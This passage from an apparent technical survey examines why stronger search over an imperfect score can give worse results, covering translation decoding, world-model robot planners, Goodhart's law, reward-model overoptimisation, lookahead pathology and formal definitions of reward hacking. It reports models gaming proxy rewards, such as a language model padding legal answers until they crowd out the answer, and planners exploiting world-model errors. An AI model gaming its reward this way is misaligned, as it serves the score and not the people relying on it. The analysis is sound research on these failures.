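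Eikema and Aziz argue in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) that the network may be fine and that the most probable translation is the wrong thing to search for. A log-probability of −9.41 means that the network would produce an empty translation about once in 12,000 tries, which is hardly a serious fault. The empty translation can still be the most probable one because a long sentence has so many reasonable translations that each has a tiny probability. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but nobody would expect to see it. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites work showing that the most probable outputs of language models are often atypical in this sense.

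Eikema and Aziz tested their view by sampling, which means choosing each word at random according to the network's probabilities. They used networks that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 translations of each sentence. The samples roughly matched human translations in length, while beam search usually gave shorter translations. Depending on the language and the test, the empty translation appeared for between 3% and 33% of the sentences, and where it appeared, it came up only 1.2 times in 1,000 on average. For 46.7% of the English news sentences, all 1,000 German translations were different. The network had learned a lot about translation, but its probabilities didn't identify one translation as the best.

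Even a perfect network can have a bad top-scoring output. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show this with a short calculation. Suppose there are N equally likely good outputs, and a fraction ε of the training examples has one of 10 bad outputs instead. A perfect network gives each good output a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/10. A good output comes first only if

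ε/10 < (1 − ε)/N.

With 20 good translations of a simple sentence, this holds as long as ε is below 1/3. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 good abstracts, and then ε has to be below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰. One bad example in a trillion would be enough to make a bad output score highest, although sampling from the network would almost never produce it.

These explanations are compatible. The experiment with separate end markers shows that a fault in the network caused most of the empty translations in that study, since the training data had no empty translations to copy. The calculation shows that the top-scoring output can still be bad after such faults are removed. In both cases the problem is a scoring error, specifically a specification error, because the translation is the outcome and the system makes no forecast that could be wrong.

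Larger networks have the same problem. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters, and the top-scoring answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further to follow instructions, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Some non-empty answers were also bad, such as a copy of the prompt. In a smaller translation model, however, the top-scoring output of a fixed length was nearly always fluent if that length was sufficient.

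Developers mostly keep the search weak. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) reports that beam widths of 4 to 10 are still the norm in commercial translation systems, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) also notes that quality declines beyond a certain width.

### A task where exact search does no harm

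In *morphological inflection*, a program has to produce the right form of a word from the word itself and a grammatical description. For example, given the German word "Bruder" (brother) and "genitive plural", it should return "Brüder". The networks used for this task are similar to those used for translation, but they produce their output one letter at a time.

Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, ran exact search on this task in 90 languages. With a Transformer, the usual type of network for translation, the top-scoring output was never empty. Greedy search missed it in only 0.68% of cases, and its accuracy was 90.34%, compared with 90.37% for exact search. With a second type of network, 2.03% of the top-scoring outputs were empty.

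This rules out the idea that networks of this kind are unsuited to producing language in general. Forster and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Inflection nearly always has one right answer, so the probability isn't spread over many good outputs, which fits Eikema and Aziz's argument. Inflection may also need far less training data. In Zarma, where the second type of network had only 56 training examples, its top-scoring output was empty 81.25% of the time. The experiments can't settle which reason matters more.

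### How beam search changes the score

If exact search gives such bad translations, beam search must be doing something other than finding high scores. In *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020) worked out a score that beam search maximises exactly. For greedy search, the score is the translation's log-probability minus a weighted penalty. At each step, the penalty is the squared difference between the *surprisal* (negative log-probability) of the chosen word and the lowest surprisal available. As the weight grows without limit, the highest-scoring translation becomes the one that greedy search returns. A similar penalty on sets of translations gives beam search.

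The penalty can reverse the ranking in the 20-word example, where the empty translation scored −9.41 and the full one −10.2. Suppose the likeliest first word has a surprisal of 0.5. Ending at once has a surprisal of 9.41, so its penalty is (9.41 − 0.5)², or about 79. With a weight of 0.1, the empty translation's score drops to about −17.3. If the full translation uses the likeliest word at every step, it has no penalty and its score stays at −10.2.

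Meister and colleagues connect this to a theory that people prefer sentences that spread information evenly. When they changed the score to penalise uneven sentences, exact search gave translations about as good as those from beam search. So limits on a search can favour good outputs in ways the score does not, and an exact search loses that benefit unless the score is changed to supply it.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

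Eikema and Aziz recommend changing the score and leaving the network as it is. *Minimum Bayes risk decoding* chooses the translation that is most similar, on average, to the translations the network would produce. It needs a utility function u(y, h), which measures how similar a candidate h is to a translation y. The program draws n translations y₁, …, yₙ from the network and returns the one with the highest value of

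(1/n) · [u(y₁, h) + … + u(yₙ, h)].

Suppose a network gives the empty translation a probability of 10% and each of ten good translations 9%, so the empty translation is the most probable. Let the similarity u be 1 between identical translations, 0.8 between two different good ones, and 0 between the empty translation and any other. The expected similarity is then 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the empty translation and 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × 0.8 ≈ 0.74 for each good one. If u were instead 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the method would return the most probable translation. Choosing the most probable translation therefore amounts to giving no credit for a near match, even one that differs only by a comma.

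Eikema and Aziz tried this with 30 samples per sentence and METEOR, another measure of overlap between translations, as the utility. On the Nepali and Sinhala tests, the new method averaged a METEOR score of 34.0 on text like the training data and 26.0 on other text, while beam search averaged 32.6 and 24.3. On German news, beam search scored higher, at 37.1 to 34.4. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because it chose its translations using METEOR, the same measure used to grade them.

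Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a bound on what the method can lose. They compare the chosen translation with the best one, judging both by their expected similarity to human translations. If u lies between 0 and 1 and comes from multiplying lists of k numbers that represent the two texts, with k at least 4, then with probability at least 1 − δ

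loss ≤ 3 √(log(1/δ)/n) + (36/n) √(k log k) + 2W.

W is a distance between the network's distribution of translations and the human one. The first two terms shrink as the number of samples grows, eventually halving with each fourfold increase, but the last term doesn't shrink. W plays the same role as the score's error e in the earlier bound, 2e + d. If u only approximates the right measure of similarity, the bound has a further term that no number of samples removes.

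The theorem describes a trend more than it guarantees quality in practice. For 30 samples, 95% confidence and the smallest allowed k, the first two terms add up to about 3.8, but the loss can't exceed 1. Ichihara and colleagues also point out that some of the best measures of translation quality, such as COMET, don't meet their assumption about u.

The new score is still a proxy. *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device* (2026) used the method to choose among 3, 5 or 10 candidates. BLEU was highest with 10, but COMET, which is meant to capture meaning, was highest with 3. The paper suggests that a larger pool favours safe, common phrasing over precision.

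Another approach is to repair the original score. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) trains a translation model so that its probabilities correlate with quality. The probabilities then predict human judgements better than some models built for that purpose. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026), widening a beam search made three language models no better or worse when the score was probability. Widening the same search improved all three when the score came from a model trained to grade each step.

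### Robot planners that search a learned model

Robot planners like the one in V-JEPA 2 use a network called a *world model* to predict the outcome of movements. They search, usually with the cross-entropy method, for movements whose predicted outcome is close to a picture of the goal. A plan's score is the distance between its predicted outcome and the goal, so lower is better.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied the known-solution test to such planners in simulation. In PushT, a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. Each task came from a 30-step segment of a recorded demonstration, with the last frame as the goal, so the recorded movements were a known solution. Using the world model DINO-WM, the planner failed on 20 of 64 tasks. Seventeen of those failures were search errors, because the known solution had a lower cost than all 900 plans the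 researchers had saved from the search. In one case, the cost was 0.091 for the known solution and 0.33 for the best saved plan.

The researchers then ran all 900 saved plans for each task in the simulator. A saved plan succeeded in only three of the 20 failures, the same three that the test had attributed to the score. Rescoring the saved plans could therefore have rescued only those three. The search had examined 9,000 plans per task, so an unsaved plan could in principle have changed how a failure was classified. In later runs, the researchers compared the known solution with every plan, except on Wall, a task in which an agent has to find the door in a wall. There, they saved only the last round of plans.

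| Environment | World model | Failures | Search errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, official test tasks | DINO-WM | 34 | 29 |
| PushT, official test tasks | JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | 25 | 19 |
| Metaworld | DINO-WM | 67 | 0 |
| Metaworld | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
| RoboCasa | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

In Metaworld a robot arm handles objects such as doors and taps, and in RoboCasa it works in a kitchen. None of the failures there were search errors by this test.

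The labels also helped to predict which failures extra candidates could repair. On the official PushT tasks, Jia and colleagues added segments of other demonstrations as candidates alongside the plans the search had found, then selected the plan with the lowest cost. This repaired 30 of the 52 search errors and none of the 10 scoring errors. But a search with four times as many samples repaired both kinds at about the same rate, fixing 16 of the 52 search errors and 3 of the 10 scoring errors.

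### Good valuations of bad predictions

To distinguish prediction errors from specification errors in Metaworld, Jia and colleagues applied the same cost to the frame the simulator actually reached. They used AUROC to measure how well the cost separated successes from failures. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a lower cost than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was 0.94 on the frames the simulator reached and 0.54 on the predicted frames.

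So the main fault in Metaworld was prediction error, which is error in the forecast m in s(x) = u(m(x)). The valuation u was mostly sound, so there was little specification error. The known solution reaches the goal exactly, so its real cost is 0, but the model predicted a cost of 0.58 for it and only 0.32 for the plans the search chose. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open.

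A further experiment measured how much specification error and prediction error each contributed. For each of 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 demonstration segments that best matched the start and goal positions of the robot's hand. At least one of the 30 worked in 95% of the tasks. Choosing by the cost of the real outcome would have found one that worked in 80% of the tasks. Choosing by predicted cost found one in about half (84 tasks with DINO-WM and 87 with JEPA-WM), compared with 45% for a random choice. The drop from 95% to 80% is specification error, because it remains even with the true outcomes. The further drop to about 50% comes from prediction error.

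Averaging the 30 movement sequences and carrying out the result, without using the model, solved 127 of the 168 tasks. Averaging cancels some of the differences between the demonstrations, and no plan is chosen because the model overrates it. But it depends heavily on the retrieval. When the researchers left out the goal position of the hand, averaging solved only 13 tasks. It also fails where a path has to be precise. On Wall, where different demonstrations go through the door at different times, averaging solved 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from the demonstrations solved 59.

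Quadrupling the number of samples had different effects on PushT and Metaworld. With DINO-WM, successes on PushT rose from 62 to 70 of 96. In Metaworld, the larger search found plans with a lower predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes rose from 27 to 34, which could be chance.

The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. Jia and colleagues kept the PushT tasks and the search the same but made DINO-WM's predictor less accurate by storing its numbers with fewer bits. Scoring errors rose from 22% of failures at full precision to 80% at 6 bits and 100% at 3 bits. Jia and colleagues concede that developers could choose between averaging and searching just as well by comparing success rates, but the diagnosis explains why one works better.

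### Counting exploitation of the model as search error

Researchers distinguish search error from model error in different ways. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) define model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve with the same world model, cost function and computing budget. These planners may use only the costs that the model assigns to plans, or the gradients of those costs, and must treat every task in the same way. Search error is the amount by which the actual planner's failure rate exceeds that minimum.

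Nobody can compute this minimum, but any better planner gives a bound on it. Yin and colleagues found a better planner by looking at how developers train the models. The models take movements in blocks of five, and the movements within a block are similar in the training data. The standard search samples all five independently, so they tend to cancel out, and the average movement of a block varies too little. The new planner samples one movement per block and holds it for all five steps. Over 1,188 attempts with three world models, it reduced failures from 135 to 61. At least 74 of the 135 failures, or 55%, were therefore search error by this definition. Allowing for chance, the figure is at least 38% with 95% confidence.

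This matters for research on world models because developers compare models by how often planning with them succeeds. On the Wall task, the better search removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while replacing its predictor with a newer one removed only 2.

Under this definition, a planner that exploits mistakes in the model is making a search error, because another planner might not exploit them. Yin and colleagues measured such exploitation in a different planner, which carries out the single plan with the lowest predicted cost. It succeeded on 6 of 24 PushT tasks when it held each movement for five steps, and 35.4% of those movements were outside the range of the training data. The median cost was 0.132 for the predicted outcomes and 0.535 for the real ones.

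Beam search translates far better than exact search, using the same network and less computing time. By Yin and colleagues' definition, nearly all of exact search's bad translations would therefore be search errors, even though exact search always finds the translation with the highest score.

| Study | What counts as a search error | Verdict when exact search returns an empty translation |
|---|---|---|
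| Stahlberg and Byrne | The search misses the highest score | Model error |
| Jia and colleagues | A known solution scores better than everything the search tried | Scoring error |
| Yin and colleagues | Another search with the same model, score and budget would have avoided the failure | Search error, if beam search translates the sentence well |

The last definition suits a developer who has to use a given model and wants to know how much a better planner could achieve. It doesn't show whether the score ranks good plans above bad ones, so a large share of search error is no reason to trust the score. Most of the failures behind the 55% figure were probably ordinary ones in which the search missed a good plan. On the 24 PushT tasks that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the standard search never left the range of the training data, so the new planner can't have performed better there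 by bringing plans back into that range.

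## Why more search can produce worse results

Exact search produced far worse translations than beam search, and some robot planners gained nothing from examining more plans. An imperfect score alone doesn't explain these results. If the score is the intended value plus independent, normally distributed noise, searching through more candidates still raises the value on average, though by less than it raises the score. More search lowers the average value only if the errors differ from this kind of noise.

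### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too high. As before, x° is the best option and x̂ the chosen one. Since x̂ has the highest score, s(x̂) ≥ s(x°), and averaging over the possible errors gives

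average s(x̂) ≥ average s(x°) = V(x°) ≥ average V(x̂).

The equality holds because the estimate of x° is right on average, and the last step holds because no option is worth more than x°.

In one of Smith and Winkler's examples, three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The disappointment is smaller when the options differ more, because errors then change the choice less often. When the true values are 1 apart, the disappointment averages 0.54 and the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54, but Smith and Winkler traced the low figures to a mistake in their simulation in a 2007 correction.

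Now suppose the intended values vary as well. Value and noise are independent, each is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is their sum. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the best score among 1,000 candidates averages 3.24 × 1.414 ≈ 4.58. Value and noise have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of any score. The winner's expected value is therefore about 2.29.

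| Candidates | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected value | Expected value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The winner's value rises with each row, and so does the gap between its score and its value. If the variances differ, the winner's expected value is its score multiplied by Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(noise)).

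Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting estimates in this way and call it "disciplined skepticism". In the model above, the adjustment halves every score. This makes the forecasts accurate but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the search returns the same candidate. The ranking can change if some scores are noisier than others. A candidate that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected value of 3/2 = 1.5, while one that scores 2 with a noise variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 2/1.25 = 1.6. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between options in randomised experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's aim, which might be to estimate the winner's value accurately or to minimise regret about the choice.

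### When the value starts to fall

The value can fall when errors are *heavy-tailed*. An error distribution has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. Very large errors are rare but not negligible. The normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error, and the score is 10. If value and error are both standard normal, a value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 10. But if the value is still normal and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for every x above 1, a value of 0 with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as 5 and 5. In this second case, a very high score is a sign of a large error and provides almost no information about the value.

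*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version for the case where value and error are independent. If the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than the value's, the expected value of candidates that score at least t tends to the average over all candidates as t grows. A very strong search then does no better than a random choice and loses whatever a moderate search had gained. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential and the value has no upper limit, the expected value of these candidates grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the value's.

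Light tails are not enough if the errors depend on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which values are standard normal and the score is exact for every candidate worth more than 1 or less than −1. Candidates in between have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A score of 6 or more is over a million times as likely to come from one of these candidates as from one that is really worth that much, so a strong search almost always returns something worth at most 1. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected value at 0, but it is 1, because candidates worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to reach a given high score.

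Errors can also grow as the search moves away from the candidates on which designers tested the score. Suppose a farm's planning program assumes that each unit of fertiliser adds one unit of yield, while the true gain from x units is x − x²/10. In tests with up to 1 unit, the program is wrong by at most 0.1. But the true gain peaks at 2.5 with 5 units, falls to zero at 10, and is −20 at 20. The largest dose always gets the highest score, so once the search includes doses above 5, extending it to larger doses makes the result worse. The protein search described earlier failed in much the same way.

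### A rare response that the score overrates

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example in which a language model has only three candidate responses to a prompt. The intended value of a response is the probability that it is acceptable. The reward is 0.6 times this probability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature that doesn't make a response acceptable.

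| Response | How often the model gives it | Acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Without any selection, the average acceptability is 0.743. The reward looks reliable on the responses the model normally gives, where its correlation with acceptability is about 0.88, but the least acceptable response has the highest reward, by 0.02.

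Gans models reinforcement learning as multiplying each response's probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation. As λ approaches 0, the probability of the third response approaches 1 and the average acceptability falls towards 0.4.

*Best-of-n sampling* leads to the same outcome and is easier to calculate. The system draws n responses and returns the one with the highest reward. It returns the third response if that appears at least once, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. Otherwise it returns the first response, unless all n draws gave the second.

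| Responses drawn | 1 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average acceptability | 0.743 | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.741 | 0.466 | 0.400 |

A developer who tested selection among four responses would correctly conclude that it helps, but with 19 or more responses, the system does worse than with no selection.

### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Researchers often discuss these failures under the name *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its popular form is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The basketball examples below come from *Goodhart Taxonomy*, an earlier blog post by Garrabrant.

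| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for noise | Height helps in basketball, but the best player may be 6′3″, and a random 7-footer is probably not as good |
| Extremal | The usual relation between score and value breaks down at extreme scores | The tallest person on record, at 8′11″, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | An action raises the score without raising the value | Someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball, because good players are tall |
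| Adversarial | Other people, with goals of their own, manipulate the score | Aspiring professionals lie about their height |

The optimiser's curse is a regressional failure. A stronger search widens the gap between score and value, but if nothing else is wrong, the candidate with the highest score is still the best choice. *Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that a second score with independent errors can give an accurate estimate of the winner's value, as long as the search didn't use it.

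A stronger search aggravates extremal failures most directly, because it reaches more extreme candidates. In Garrabrant's mathematical example, score and value are correlated and normally distributed, but only points within some large distance r of the origin are allowed. At first, drawing more candidates produces higher values. But the highest possible score is r, and a point with that score has a value of 0, so a large enough sample will lead the search there. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because the change in behaviour can be sudden.

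Whether a search can fail causally depends on whether its candidates are existing things or actions. Choosing the tallest of several applicants doesn't change anyone's height, so a search that only selects among existing things can't fail in this way, however strong it is. If the candidates are actions, a stronger search can find more ways to change the measurement without changing what it is meant to measure.

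Adversarial failures require someone else to act, but a stronger search makes manipulation more rewarding, because an adversary who knows that the search will return the top-scoring candidate needs to tamper with only a few. Several of these mechanisms can operate at once.

### Measured overoptimisation

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first systematic measurements of overoptimisation in language models. Others had often seen the effect, but measuring it carefully requires many human judgements. The researchers replaced the humans with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score stood in for the intended value. They used it to pick the better response in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained *proxy* reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. They then searched for responses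 with high proxy scores and recorded the gold scores as well.

They used both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, which gradually changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. To measure how far each method had moved from the original model's behaviour, they used the *KL divergence*. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities of response x under the new and original behaviour, then

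KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)), summed over all responses.

This is zero if the behaviour hasn't changed. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. Writing d for √KL, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score closely followed

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. To take made-up values, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 responses. With 60,000 responses, about a third of the peak gain has gone.

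The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data they used to choose it. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the search than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to overoptimise them, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the strength of different searches. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy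 scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain these curves. For such noise, Gao and colleagues derive the same formula as in the optimiser's curse, which predicts that the gold score will keep rising with the proxy score. The gold score fell, so either the noise had a different distribution or some other kind of Goodhart failure also occurred.

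The gold model makes the experiment affordable but limits what it shows about people. Its judgements were perfectly consistent, unlike human ones. It also makes scoring errors, and the proxies may make some of the same ones because they were built on the same family of models. If a response scores well because of a shared error, the gold score can keep rising when people would already see a decline.

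### How much search the data can support

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they selected the best of up to 8,192 responses.

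The peak gain in gold score grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for a linear fit in √M and 57.1% for one in M. A linear fit in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy show that growth is slow but don't settle the exact formula. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

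The theory behind this formula is close to the calculation with 1,000 candidates. Suppose the gold scores of different responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about any others, so the search can gain no more than it would by picking the best of those 2M. If every response is relevant to every prompt, this gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). A separate argument shows that a search with a KL divergence of at most K gains at most σ√(2K), which accounts for the square root in the earlier curves. The smaller of the two bounds limits the gain.

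Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the first bound by only 37%. The theory also suggests that the limit on KL divergence, which controls how hard to search, should grow in line with log M. A smaller limit wastes data, while a larger one adds risk without raising the highest possible gain.

These bounds explain why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. If each response's proxy score equalled its true expected gold score given the data, stronger optimisation would never lower the average gold score. The decline happens because real proxies fall short of this. Aouad and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a model in place of people. They also reweighted sampled responses instead of training a language model, and the gold scores they examined were not quite normal.

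### Why real proxies lose value

Heavy-tailed errors could in principle explain the measured decline. They would also defeat the common precaution of penalising KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose the chance of an error above x is again 1/x³, and a model learns to give responses with errors above 10,000 once in every 1,000 tries. Its average score rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.02. With normal errors, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 50,000, because such responses were originally almost impossible. Kwa and colleagues proved that under heavy-tailed errors a model can reach any average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

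Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though one set of random inputs was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. But if errors are light-tailed and independent of the value, the theorems rule out the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, so Kwa and colleagues conclude that errors and values probably depend on each other. They allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that OpenAI's reward models, which Gao and colleagues used, might have had them.

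One source of dependence is competition for limited space. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to end with the answer.

As training went on, responses grew until they filled the length limit and left no room for the answer. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. The 65.7% comes from only about 35 answers, but it suggests that the model hadn't simply become worse at law. The extra text raised the score while crowding out the answers people wanted, so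 the score's error grew as the responses became less valuable. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing itself.

### Game-tree pathology

Around 1980, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied games in which looking further ahead with minimax search, the method Shannon had proposed for chess, makes a program more likely to choose the wrong move. Researchers call this effect *game-tree pathology* or *lookahead pathology*.

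A small calculation shows how more search can produce worse results. Suppose that each player always has two moves, that the outcomes of different positions are independent, and that the share of won positions is the same at every depth. Suppose also that the program's evaluation function labels positions "won" or "lost" for the player to move, and is wrong 10% of the time at any depth. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent.

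To recognise a lost position by looking one move ahead, the program has to judge both resulting positions correctly. It does so with probability 0.9² = 0.81, so its error rate on lost positions rises to 19%. On won positions it falls to about 7%, because the program usually goes wrong only if it misjudges the winning move. As the program looks further ahead, each of these rates alternately rises and falls, but the overall error rate keeps growing, from 14% for two moves of lookahead to 19% for four and 25% for six.

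The optimiser's curse applies at every level of the tree. Each maximisation favours positions that the evaluation overrates, and each minimisation favours positions that it underrates. Abramson (2013) explains in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, a paper written in the 1980s, that the program makes a statistical mistake by computing the minimax of its estimates instead of estimating the minimax value.

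Pearl's standard example is a game called board splitting, played on a square board filled at random with 1s and 0s. The first player cuts the board into vertical strips and keeps one. The second player cuts that strip horizontally and keeps one piece. They continue until one square is left, and the second player wins if that square contains a 1. Counting the 1s evaluates a position fairly accurately, and more accurately as the board shrinks. But if the game has enough strips and rounds, searching deeper can lower the chance of choosing a correct move.

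Pearl calculated that an evaluation function has to become over 50% more accurate with each level of search to avoid pathology. Few do, but in most games some lines end early, and a deeper search reaches more of these endings, where the values are exact. Abramson tested whether exact values prevent pathology by changing the evaluation to detect some forced wins in board splitting, such as a full row of 1s for the second player. He had programs play 100 random games at each search depth. The new evaluation avoided pathology in every setting where counting 1s had produced it.

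Nau and colleagues later combined the competing explanations. As Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, report, this work, from 2010, found that three factors matter:

- **Branching factor**, the number of moves available. More moves mean more chances to misjudge one. With ten moves instead of two, the program above would recognise a lost position only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time.
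- **Local similarity**, the degree to which nearby positions have similar values. If they do, a won position often has several winning moves, and misjudging one of them does less harm.
- **Granularity**, the number of different values that the evaluation function can return. An evaluation that returns only "won" or "lost" leaves many ties and can't separate a clear advantage from a doubtful one.

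Pathology was worst in games with many moves, little similarity between nearby positions, and few possible evaluation values. Chess has many moves, but most of them leave the position largely unchanged, and even Shannon's simple evaluation scored positions in tenths of a point. Chess also has many early checkmates and other forced results that a deeper search can find. Deeper search therefore improves play in chess as a whole, and it was a key reason for the success of IBM's Deep Blue. But Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some sub-games of chess and in some variants of Kalah, a game in which players move seeds between pits.

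Nguyen and Ramanujan show that pathology can occur even with a perfect evaluation function. They studied a common form of Monte Carlo tree search, which rates a move by the average result of the positions explored after it. In one class of artificial games, every move but the best one turns a won position into a lost one. Far enough down the tree, wins are about as common after a bad move as after a good one, so a deep search gives both moves nearly the same average. Their theorem applies only when the program explores almost regardless of the results so far. For a search of 1,000 positions, the setting that controls exploration would have to be about 8,500, whereas programs normally use values around 1. In experiments on a wider range of artificial games, they found pathology under many other conditions.

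## What the theorems on proxy objectives prove

The measurements of overoptimisation came from particular language models and proxies, but researchers have also proved theorems about whole classes of proxies. Some show only that a proxy can disagree with the intended value, while others show how large the loss can be, when it starts, or how far a search can safely go.

Most of these theorems use a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step, the agent's state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function gives a number to each action in each state. The candidates are policies, and a policy's score is the total reward it earns on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. One reward function gives the proxy s, and another gives the intended value V.

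### When two rewards can disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains policies π and π′ with

s(π) > s(π′) but V(π) < V(π′).

The proxy and intended reward functions are *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy value while lowering the intended value.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's values are hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen, they are unhackable, because a higher proxy score never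 means a worse result for the owner. A higher score requires cleaning at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, which gains the owner at least 1, and leaving the kitchen dirty loses at most 1.

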